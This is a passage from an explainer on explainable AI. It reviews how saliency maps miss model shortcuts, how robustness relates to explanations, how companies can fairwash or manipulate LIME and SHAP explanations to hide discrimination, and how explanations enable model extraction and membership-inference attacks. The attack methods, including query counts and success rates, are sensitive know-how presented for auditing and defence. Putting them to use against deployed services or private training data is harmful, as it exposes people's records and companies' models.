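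A tester who doesn't suspect the tag will mostly look at pictures without one, and no map of such a picture can highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of untagged pictures and found a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has only one of the two networks and can't make the comparison.

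*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it detects unknown shortcuts, and argues, more hopefully, that some types may be effective. SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding is also evidence that explanations can sometimes reveal an unsuspected shortcut. SpRAy compared explanations across a whole class, and the pictures it examined contained the shortcut.

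### Whether people catch a faulty model

Even an accurate map is useful only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients respectively, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

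The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants knew that the model in the study might rely on a spurious signal.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, participants not warned | Faulty model, participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

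These are again median ratings from 1 to 5. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines in advance, so someone who thinks to test for tags can directly measure how much the model relies on the tag. People who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound model a median of only 3, which suggests that they were doubtful in general more than that they had detected the fault.

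Clinicians did little better in a larger experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the model's predictions.

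| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and explanations recovered about 2 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is still possible, but the experiment rules out heat maps as a reliable way to protect clinicians from a bad model.

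### Suspect, alter, measure

In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues needed no explanation to establish which networks were faulty. They pasted in the tag and counted the changed decisions. Anyone who suspects a particular feature can do the same, and the horse and X-ray studies followed much the same procedure:

1. Draw up a list of suspects. Poor results on outside data, groups of unusual heat maps, and knowledge of how the data were collected can all supply them. If a saliency map is the source, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it on pictures that contain the suspected feature, for the class the feature would favour.
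2. Add the feature to pictures that lack it, or remove it from pictures that have it, and leave everything else alone.
3. Measure how often the decision changes, and compare this with an irrelevant change of the same size.

Suppose a hospital tag accompanied one class of X-rays in training. If pasting the tag onto 200 X-rays moves 170 of them into that class, and pasting a random patch moves only 6, the network relies on the tag, even if its saliency maps don't highlight it. If the tag instead moves 5, about as many as the patch, a saliency map that highlights the tag is a false positive.

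Cutting and pasting works for tags and markers but not for a patient's sex or the angle of an X-ray. To explore such differences, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The altered images differed from the originals in their lungs, markers and borders all at once, so they helped identify features that might matter but could not show how much each one did.

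### Clearer maps from robust networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, as a side effect of adversarial training, a network's gradient maps show the outlines of the object, whereas an ordinary network's maps look like noise. It may therefore be possible to judge a network's robustness from its gradient maps.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the effect with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x. The shortest change that reverses its decision has length

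|w · x| / ‖w‖

They then define the alignment between an input and its gradient map as

α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

The gradient of the linear score is w, so the two quantities are equal. For an input of a given length, the decision is hardest to reverse when the map is proportional to the input and so looks most like the picture.

The match breaks down once the score includes a constant. The table compares three classifiers at the input (3, 4).

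| Score | Gradient | Alignment | Distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.1 |

The last two classifiers have exactly the same map, a perfect copy of the input, yet one is fifty times as easy to fool as the other. Etmann and colleagues prove that for a relu network, the distance to the boundary, estimated by treating the network as linear near the input, is at most the alignment plus a term that depends on the network's constants. (Here the alignment uses the difference between the top logit and its nearest rival.) Because this is only an upper limit, high alignment doesn't mean the network is robust at that input, though low alignment with small constants does mean it is fragile there.

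They tested the relationship on 16 networks trained on MNIST and versions of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with a different penalty on the size of the gradient. More robust ImageNet networks had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off. But they found no correlation between alignment and robustness across individual ImageNet pictures within one network. A clear map of one photograph therefore doesn't indicate how easily an attacker could change that photograph's label.

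The effect also depends on the explanation method. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks and checked whether the maps pointed to the main object. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better with gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. The difference was not significant with GradCAM and similar methods, or with methods that mask parts of the image.

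Three ways of training a ResNet-50 show how loosely maps and robustness are related.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 0.35% |
| Adversarial pictures only | 56.25% | 36.11% |
| Ordinary and adversarial pictures (AdvProp) | 77.01% | 73.55% |

The AdvProp network held up best under attack, but Nourelahi and colleagues found that AdvProp networks did not have better explanations than those trained only on adversarial pictures. In their examples, gradient maps became cleaner the more a network had trained on adversarial pictures. The 73.55% figure is so close to the accuracy without an attack that the seven-step attack may have been too weak. The choice of test can also determine which networks seem to have better explanations. Insertion tests favoured ordinary networks and deletion tests favoured robust ones, largely because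 robust networks give lower confidence scores.

A 2026 theorem explains why the maps of adversarially trained networks are sparse, meaning that most pixels score close to zero. A linear model illustrates the idea. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can shift the model's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so defending against this attacker means keeping that sum small. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in the first feature and by 1 in the second, and the model must separate their scores by 1. The weights (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) both do this, but the first pair sums to 0.6 and the second to 0.5. The better defence is therefore to drop the weaker feature, even though it carries information.

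Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this argument to relu networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the width of the layer grow, and the attack size and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible error (strictly, some subsequence of them does). Among all such classifiers, it minimises

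(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data) + α · (complexity of f)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size, and the complexity is the smallest weight penalty with which a network of this kind can represent f.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, and the training objective it analyses matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain loss functions. But experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agreed with it. In further tests, training against attacks limited by straight-line distance, rather than by the largest change to any pixel, did not make the gradients sparser by the measure used. Lunk and colleagues take this as support for the view that sparsity comes from training against one particular kind of attack. If so, a sparse map reflects how the network was trained, and a network trained to resist other attacks may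 not have one.

A vendor could also produce a clear map on purpose, using the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out to add the same function to every logit. This would give a fragile network attractive logit gradients without making it any harder to fool. To find out whether a network is robust, a tester has to attack it or prove that no attack within a given size can succeed.

### Training a network on its explanations

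If robust networks have tidy gradients, perhaps forcing a network to have tidy gradients will make it robust. The simplest version adds the size of the gradient to the training loss:

loss(x) + λ · ‖∇loss(x)‖²

A small change δ to the input changes the loss by about ∇loss(x) · δ, so a smaller gradient limits how much an attacker can raise the loss with a small change. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) penalized large input gradients during training and reported gains in both robustness and interpretability. Etmann and colleagues used the same penalty to make their series of increasingly robust networks.

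The argument holds only as far as the network is roughly linear. Take the score

1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5)))

with approval above 0.5. At x = 0.52 the slope is about 0.000002, so the penalty has almost nothing to reduce, but lowering x by slightly more than 0.02 reverses the decision. An attack that follows the gradient may stall there, while one that simply tries other inputs succeeds. Small gradients on the training data are therefore not enough, and a defence of this kind also has to survive attacks that don't use its gradients.

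A more targeted method tells the network which features to ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the penalty

λ · Σ (aᵢ · gᵢ)²

where aᵢ is 1 for features that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and gᵢ is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to feature i. In the earlier example of two identical features, any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data. Marking the second feature pushes its weight to 0 and the first one's to 1, and the model then keeps working on new data where the second feature is wrong. In one of their tests, each training digit had a grey patch in a corner whose shade gave away the answer, while the test digits had random shades. Marking the patches restored most of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost.

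This method can only repair shortcuts that someone already knows about. If nobody has marked a third copy of the feature, the network can use that copy instead. The penalty also controls gradients only at the training inputs, so a network can still respond to a large change in a marked feature even when its gradient there is close to zero. After the repair, a tester should alter the feature and count the changed decisions again rather than rely on a saliency map, because the training has directly adjusted the map.

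Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, use saliency maps to generate training examples. The saliency map is the gradient of the correct class's score, so moving a picture in the opposite direction lowers that score fastest. They therefore move training pictures in a direction taken from a fixed map, which avoids searching for a new attack at every step. They report better robustness on four image datasets, with larger gains from finer maps and further gains when they combine the method with standard adversarial training.

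But the method also worked when the saliency maps were replaced with bounding boxes, rectangles that people had drawn around the objects. A bounding box contains no information about the network, so the gain does not depend on a faithful explanation of it. The gain more likely comes from training on pictures with altered objects, as in other forms of adversarial training.

### Flagging adversarial inputs

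A company that can't make its network robust might still try to detect attacks using explanations. When the network labels an adversarial picture of one person as someone else, the explanation should, in principle, look odd, because the network hasn't relied on the usual features of a face.

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) used this idea to detect adversarial pictures in face recognition. They identified the neurons linked to facial features people recognise, such as the eyes and nose, then made a copy of the network that strengthened those neurons and weakened the others. The detector flagged a photograph if the copy and the original disagreed about it. They reported that it caught 94% of adversarial pictures from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary ones.

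Those attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, designed attacks that were, and they defeated it. Detectors that directly compare saliency maps face a similar threat. An attacker could adapt the search that Dombrowski and colleagues used to manipulate maps, to look for an image whose label changes but whose map stays close to normal. A detection rate measured only on attacks that ignored the detector is weak evidence of how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it.

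## Using explanations to check fairness

Suppose a lender's software approves every applicant from the north of the country and refuses everyone else. Among the applicants, 60% of group A and 30% of group B live in the north, so the groups' approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. The software never uses the group field, so gradients and occlusion both give that field a score of zero for every applicant.

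The zero is correct, but an auditor who took it as proof of fairness would miss the whole disparity. Region acts as a proxy for group, carrying information about group into the decision. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and take nonzero importance as proof of a disparity. Suppose the lender also approves three in seven of group B's southern applicants, chosen by lot. It then approves 60% of both groups, even though the group field now decides the outcome for many people. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) points out that low importance of a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

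An auditor therefore has to measure group disparity from the decisions themselves, which doesn't require explaining the model. In the original example, a random sample of 500 decisions from each group would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 36 percentage points for the disparity.

### Tracing a disparity to its source

Once an auditor has measured a disparity, an attribution can help to locate its source. If the auditor uses a complete method such as SHAP, averages the scores φᵢ within each group and subtracts one average from the other, the baseline cancels:

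Σᵢ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B) = average output in A − average output in B

Each feature thus gets a share of the disparity. If the two groups are the same size, the lender approves 45% of all applicants. A SHAP estimator that treats the features as independent gives region a score of 0.55 for a northerner and −0.45 for a southerner. These scores average 0.15 in group A and −0.15 in group B, so region accounts for all 30 points of the disparity.

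SHAP's own definition gives a different answer, because it fills in missing features using applicants who share the known ones, and an applicant's group helps predict their region.

| How SHAP fills in missing features | Region's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Treating features as independent | 30 points | 0 points |
| Using applicants who share the known features | 15 points | 15 points |

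The first version is more useful for repairing the software because it identifies the field the software uses. The auditor can then confirm that region is a proxy by comparing where the two groups live. A model retrained without that field could use another proxy, such as the applicant's bank branch, so the auditor has to measure the disparity again after the repair.

These calculations cannot determine whether region is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. Deck and colleagues criticise researchers for leaving such moral assumptions unstated. For instance, a researcher whose fairness test checks only for direct use of a protected attribute assumes that all other differences between groups result from personal choices, not structural injustice.

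Explanations can also help people contest individual decisions. A southern applicant who learns that her region decided her case can challenge that reason, even if she knows nothing about other applicants. If changing only her group would have reversed the decision, she has direct evidence of discrimination. But the lender in the example would pass that test, because it refuses southerners from both groups. She also has to trust the explanation, and Deck and colleagues cite a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that someone who receives only one explanation from a remote system cannot detect a lie in it.

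### How well the usual claims hold up

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. The table summarises the survey's assessment of each.

| Claim about explanations | Support |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair, in some unspecified sense | Too vague to support. A fully transparent model can still be unfair. |
| They let people report on formal fairness | Weak for group fairness. At most they show whether a model uses a protected attribute, and companies can manipulate them. |
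| They reveal the sources of unfairness | Partial. The answer depends on assumptions about causes and about which people are similar. |
| They help to reduce unfairness | Partial. Several methods exist, but some could make unfairness worse. |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | Mixed. Some explanations help people to recognise unfairness, and others mislead them. |
| They make people see a system as fairer | Tentative, and not always a desirable goal. |
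| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Little evidence of practical benefit. |

Forcing a classifier to ignore differences between groups can make unfairness worse when the same feature means different things in different groups. Hateful language, for example, varies with the group it targets, so such a classifier may learn the patterns that suit the majority and miss abuse directed at a minority.

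The survey assessed published arguments and evidence but included no new experiments, and its literature search ended in September 2022. Later work has tested some of the claims directly.

### Tests on hate-speech classifiers

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They tested whether explanations could be used to identify biased predictions, pick the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

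Wang and colleagues measured the bias of a single prediction by swapping the words that name a group, such as "black" for "white", and recording how much the model's probability for its original label changed. They then checked whether explanations gave those words larger scores when the bias was larger. Scores from the best methods tracked the bias well. When they split 4,000 predictions from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by the size of the gradient on the group words, the average bias was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half.

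Asking a language model to judge the predictions worked less well. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399 of them as biased. The flagged predictions had an average bias of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

The success of the explanations is not very surprising. Occlusion, one of the best methods, measures how the model's output changes when a group word is removed, which is close to measuring how it changes when the word is replaced with another. Anyone who can swap the words can measure the bias directly, so explanations are more useful for texts in which a sensible swap is hard to write.

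The explanations were unreliable for choosing between models. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring bias by swapping words in a separate set of comments. Neither approach predicted better than chance how the models would rank on group disparities in the test data.

Improving one of the two kinds of fairness can make the other worse. Wang and colleagues retrained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped. For race, the average bias from swapping words fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap between the two groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

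Explanations were more successful in training, where penalising large attributions to group words reduced several disparities, often with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues found that lowering the importance of a protected attribute could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they chose the strength of the penalty, using both accuracy and measured fairness. Their success therefore also depended on measuring the fairness of the model's predictions.

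### Fairwashing

A company accused of discrimination has a motive to present a misleading explanation of its model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that the company could find one that appears faithful. They trained random forests on two datasets, then searched for short lists of rules that mostly agreed with each forest but treated demographic groups more equally. A company could give an auditor such a list as a summary of its model.

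Adult Income is a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers used it to compare men and women. ProPublica Recidivism contains records of criminal defendants in Florida, and they used it to compare racial groups. Unfairness in the table is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the positive prediction.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Decisions on which they agree |
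|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the Adult Income model and last for its rule list. The researchers also produced explanations for individuals, including 2,634 women in the Adult Income data whom the model had rejected and for whom its decisions about similar people were noticeably unfair. For each woman, they found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no disparity among similar people.

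An alert auditor might reject the ProPublica rule list because it disagrees with the model on a quarter of decisions. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), reports closer agreement. It covered four datasets, several types of model including deep networks, and four definitions of group fairness. Simple logistic regressions were less than half as unfair as the models they explained, and agreed with them on more than 92% of decisions for Adult Income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for credit-card default. The credit-card figure means little, because the models being explained had disparities of only about 1 to 4 points.

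Agreement was about as high for people these explanations had not been designed for, and also for other models trained on the same task. The researchers had expected the explanations to fail on new people, which would have given auditors a way to detect them.

An explanation can agree with a model on almost every decision and still hide a disparity that affects a small group. Suppose group B makes up 10% of a lender's applicants and faces a 30-point disparity. An explanation can hide the whole disparity by misdescribing 30% of the decisions about group B. Those are only 3% of all decisions, so the explanation still agrees with the model 97% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for each group would expose the problem, because agreement would be 100% for group A and 70% for group B.

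Attributions can also be manipulated. A model can discriminate against real people but not on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use, many of which look unlike any real applicant. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a model for which race was the only important feature. In its examples, race disappeared from the LIME explanation and became much less prominent in the SHAP one. The hidden discrimination in the loan model with the tax field also depends on how a model behaves on inputs unlike real data.

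### What an auditor needs

How much protection an auditor needs depends on the interests of whoever provides the explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adopts a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. Data scientists debugging their own company's model want the truth, and several different explanations can help them find it. A bank accused of discrimination by a customer has a reason to choose whichever explanation makes it look best, and it can do so without saying anything technically false.

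In an adversarial setting, an auditor should not rely on explanations that the company supplies. A sound audit needs:

1. A sample of real decisions that the auditor has drawn. A company that picks the sample can make it look fair, and Fukuchi and colleagues have shown that such a selection can be hard to detect.
2. The group of each person in the sample, and for some definitions of fairness the true outcome. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
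3. Permission to run the deployed model on altered applications, in a way that does not let the model distinguish the audit from ordinary use. The auditor should also check some of the results against the company's records of live decisions.
4. Control over the explanation method, its baseline and its random seed, if the audit uses explanations at all.

The law can make demographic data hard to obtain. According to Datta and colleagues, American credit rules stop lenders from collecting it in connection with a credit transaction. The rules are meant to prevent discrimination, but they also deprive auditors of the data they need to measure it.

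One technical counter-measure, from the 2021 study by Aïvodji and colleagues, is to calculate the range of unfairness among all the simple models that agree closely with the company's model. If that range is wide, a fair-looking summary is weak evidence that the company's model is fair, because the company could have chosen it over many less flattering ones. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack on LIME and SHAP, though an adaptive attack might still defeat it.

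Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make the stronger claim that no post-hoc method limited to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Their proof sketch uses a model that behaves fairly on every input the explanation method tries and unfairly on real applicants. The argument works if the model can distinguish those test inputs from real applicants. An auditor can still measure disparities on a random sample of live decisions, because there are no separate test inputs for the model to detect.

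### Explanations that serve some groups worse

An explanation method that isn't designed to mislead may still describe a model less accurately for some groups than for others. For example, a simple summary might agree with a model on 95% of all decisions and on 98% of those about a majority group. If that group makes up 90% of applicants, the summary agrees with the model on only 68% of decisions about the minority. Fitting one summary to all applicants makes this gap more likely, because errors about a small group add little to the total error.

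Ferry and colleagues describe two studies that found such gaps in practice. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the American justice system. It found that explanations matched the model significantly more closely for some groups than for others. It suggests that training methods designed for robustness can narrow the gaps, and that users should be told about any that remain. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) also compared stability and several other properties. It found that minorities often received worse explanations, but that the size of the gap depended on both the model and the explanation method. A company could therefore reduce the gap by comparing methods group by group before choosing one.

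Explanations may also make a fair model look unfair, the opposite of fairwashing. Ferry and colleagues cite work in which explanations of a fair model's decisions wrongly appeared to rely on protected attributes. An auditor who trusted these explanations could falsely accuse a company of discrimination.

Recourse can be unequal even if approval rates are equal. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of each group, but to be approved, refused applicants need another $1,000 of income on average in group A and another $5,000 in group B. Statistical parity holds, yet recourse is much harder for group B. Some methods equalise the effort recourse takes, although Deck and colleagues warn that a company can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide differences between groups. Minorities can also face greater privacy risks when a company releases explanations.

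Popoola and Sheppard try to bring these problems under one definition. Among people with the same task-relevant features, explanations should follow the same distribution in every group. They add five requirements:

- Similar people receive similar explanations, whatever their group.
- An explanation stays the same if only the protected attribute changes.
- The overall distribution of explanations is similar across groups.
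- Acting on an explanation costs each group about the same.
- People in every group are equally able to understand and use the explanations.

No existing measure covers the last requirement, which would need studies with real recipients.

Whether a model meets the definition depends heavily on which features someone decides are relevant. If region counts as relevant, the lender in the first example passes despite its 30-point disparity, because everyone from the same region gets the same explanation. The lender fails if region is treated as a proxy. The definition also has to apply to the model and explanation together, because a faithful explanation of a model that discriminates directly should change with the applicant's group. Forcing the explanation alone to stay the same would be a form of fairwashing.

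### When a simpler model is less fair

Replacing a deep network with an inherently interpretable model makes some of these manipulations harder, but the model's simplicity can increase a disparity. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. Northerners repay 80% of the time and southerners 50%, so a rule that uses only region refuses every southerner. Now suppose that one in five southerners in each group has savings and repays 90% of the time, while the others repay 40%.

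| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Region and savings | 68% | 44% | 24 points |

The more complex rule is also more accurate because it stops refusing people who nearly always repay. It helps group B more because a larger share of that group lives in the south.

Ferry and colleagues report a theorem that generalises this effect. They treat a model as a set of cells, each containing people who get the same score, and simplification as merging cells. For every non-trivial simplification that ignores group membership, some more complex model is both more accurate and fairer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that model, and a given deep network may well be less fair than a short list of rules.

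Experiments have given mixed results. One study that Ferry and colleagues describe measured complexity by the number of available features. The effect on fairness depended mainly on how the protected attribute correlated with the other features and with the outcome. When the protected attribute correlated with the outcome, letting the model use it greatly increased unfairness, so adding information can widen a disparity as well as narrow it.

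Making an interpretable model fair can make it harder to understand. Some methods transform the input fields to remove their correlation with a protected attribute, so a field called "income" may no longer contain a person's actual income. Others adjust the model's outputs afterwards, so following the original rules may not lead to the final decision. Training the best possible rule list or decision tree under a fairness constraint avoids these problems but often takes a lot of computation. A lender choosing between a simple model and a complex one should compare their disparities between groups as well as their accuracy.

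### Effects on people's judgement and decisions

Explanations affect how fair a system seems, but this doesn't always match how fair it is. The studies that Deck and colleagues review suggest that explanations often make people feel better informed, but are mostly inconclusive about whether explanations change how fair people consider the process or the outcome. A plausible reason, from Lee and colleagues (2019), is that an explanation can make a system seem more open while also revealing features that people object to.

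Other influences can outweigh the content of the explanation. Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that it mattered most whether the outcome was favourable, and that people tended to see unfavourable outcomes as unfair whatever explanation they received. Angerschmid and colleagues found that explanations could raise trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the system as unfair. A company that wants fewer complaints may therefore benefit from explanations that do not make its decisions fairer. An experiment by John-Mathews suggests that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal an unfair decision.

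Deck and colleagues argue that the aim should be for people to see a system as fair only when it is. This matters most when a person makes the final decision. In separate work, Schoeffer, a co-author of the survey, and other colleagues argue that mistaken impressions of fairness may lead people to accept wrong recommendations or overrule correct ones. They say that LIME and SHAP show people whether a model uses a protected attribute, but that this is an unreliable guide to whether its outcomes are fair.

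Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. They report from a human study that signals from explanations can help people audit classifiers for bias. However, their auditors were looking for single biased predictions, which is a different task from reducing a group disparity. For example, a loan officer might review the decisions of the lender that approves some of group B's southern applicants to equalise approval rates. If an explanation highlights the group field, the officer may reasonably suspect discrimination and overrule those approvals, which would bring back the 30-point disparity. Under the original policy, the explanation would highlight only region, and the officer might see nothing to correct.

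## Releasing explanations without exposing private data or the model

An outsider may use the explanations a lender sends out to copy its model (model extraction), find out whose records it was trained on (membership inference), or work out what an applicant wrote on the form (model inversion). *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such attacks. Thirteen cover extraction, nine cover membership inference and four cover inversion, with one study counted under both extraction and membership inference.

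### What to settle before release

The risk depends on who asks for the explanation, whose record it describes, what the service returns and what else the attacker knows. An applicant who reads the explanation of her own refusal learns nothing new about her income, but a thief who finds it in her email may learn a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues complain that papers use the term "black-box" both for services that return only a yes or no and for those that return a full gradient, although an attacker can learn far more from the gradient.

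Attackers can get explanations without querying the explanation service. They may find a report that a customer shared or lost, or have access to the company's internal tools. A company may also publish a simple summary of its model, which it cannot take back. Switching off the explanation service does not remove the threat, because an attacker can train a copy of the model on its predictions and then generate explanations from the copy.

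Oksuz and colleagues define the leakage due to explanations as a difference:

leakage = attack success with predictions and explanations − attack success with predictions alone

To measure how much an explanation reveals, a study must compare attacks with and without it, keeping the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries the same. For example, a logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the fields into a probability p, and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the list of weights. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.21 when p is 0.7, so the size of the gradient shows how confident the model is. An attacker who knows the weights gains nothing from the gradient if the service already reports p, but learns the model's confidence if the service reports only approval or refusal. Many studies do not isolate the effect of the explanation because they introduce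 a better attack at the same time.

### Copying the model

For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient reveals all of them. A relu network takes more queries. Each hidden unit adds its weights to the gradient only when it is on, so comparing the gradients just before and after a unit switches reveals that unit's weights. Milli and colleagues (2019) proved that, under certain independence assumptions, about h log h gradient queries recover a network with one hidden layer of h units. With queries that return only labels, recovery takes at least about d · h, where d is the number of input features. For 10 units and 784 pixels, that is roughly 23 gradient queries compared with 7,840 label queries, ignoring constant factors.

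In their experiments, a copy of a convolutional network for MNIST digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten. This reduction can matter less when the attacker has no data to start from. Oksuz and colleagues also describe an attack called MEGEX, in which gradients reduced the queries needed for a CIFAR-10 copy with 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still more than all but a few services would let one customer send.

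Counterfactuals reveal the decision boundary. The lender from the worked example approves anyone whose two features add up to at least 0.5, so it refuses an applicant at (0.1, 0.1). The nearest approved point is (0.25, 0.25). An attacker who knows that the boundary is straight and that the service returns the nearest approved point can draw the whole boundary, because it passes through (0.25, 0.25) at a right angle to the line from the applicant to that point.

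Real services are less exact, but their counterfactuals still help someone copy the model. With 1,000 queries and only the separate distribution of each feature, Aïvodji and colleagues built a copy that agreed with an Adult Income model on about 93% of decisions. The copy improved when the service returned several different counterfactuals, which also gives applicants more choice. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, so an interpretable model is no safer from copying, at least if the service returns the closest counterfactuals.

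LIME and SHAP scores help the attacker less directly, by showing which features to vary in the next query. One such attack used 100 queries to produce a close copy of a logistic regression on breast cancer data, but pixel-level scores for images did not help it.

The company bears most of the direct harm from extraction. The public may benefit if an outside auditor uses the same techniques to study a model its owner refuses to share. But a copy of the model also lets an attacker prepare attacks on people's data without sending the company more queries.

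### Finding out whose records trained the model

Shokri and colleagues (2021) showed that explanations can reveal membership, meaning whether a person's record was in the training data. Membership is most sensitive when everyone in the data has something in common, such as treatment at a cancer clinic. A network's predictions tend to be more confident for records it was trained on, and confident predictions usually have small gradients, as in the logistic example. The scores in a member's explanation therefore tend to vary less from one feature to the next, and an attacker can guess "member" whenever this variance is low.

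Integrated gradients and LRP leaked less than plain gradients. The amount leaked also depended on the number of features and classes and on overfitting (how much better the network does on its training data than on new data). LIME and SmoothGrad gave this attack no useful signal, but later attacks have succeeded with both.

Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) used the distance from a record to its counterfactual to guess whether the record was in the training data, since training often pushes the decision boundary away from training records. In their strongest reported result, on credit data, the attack found 5.13% of members while wrongly naming 1% of non-members. If the attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack names about 51 members and wrongly names 10 non-members. Random guessing with the same number of false accusations would find 10 members. The 51 have little protection,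 even though the attack misses most members. In several tests on other datasets, the same attack performed close to random guessing.

An attack by Liu and colleagues (2024) alters the pixels that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and records how the network's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the network's training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. However, a version that altered parts of the image selected without an explanation also did much better than older attacks. Part of the improvement therefore comes from probing the network many times, so the figures overstate the leakage due to explanations.

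Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, need only one query for each person they test. LIME's linear model g has weights w, so the attacker can estimate the distance from a record x to the decision boundary as

|g(x) − 0.5| / ‖w‖

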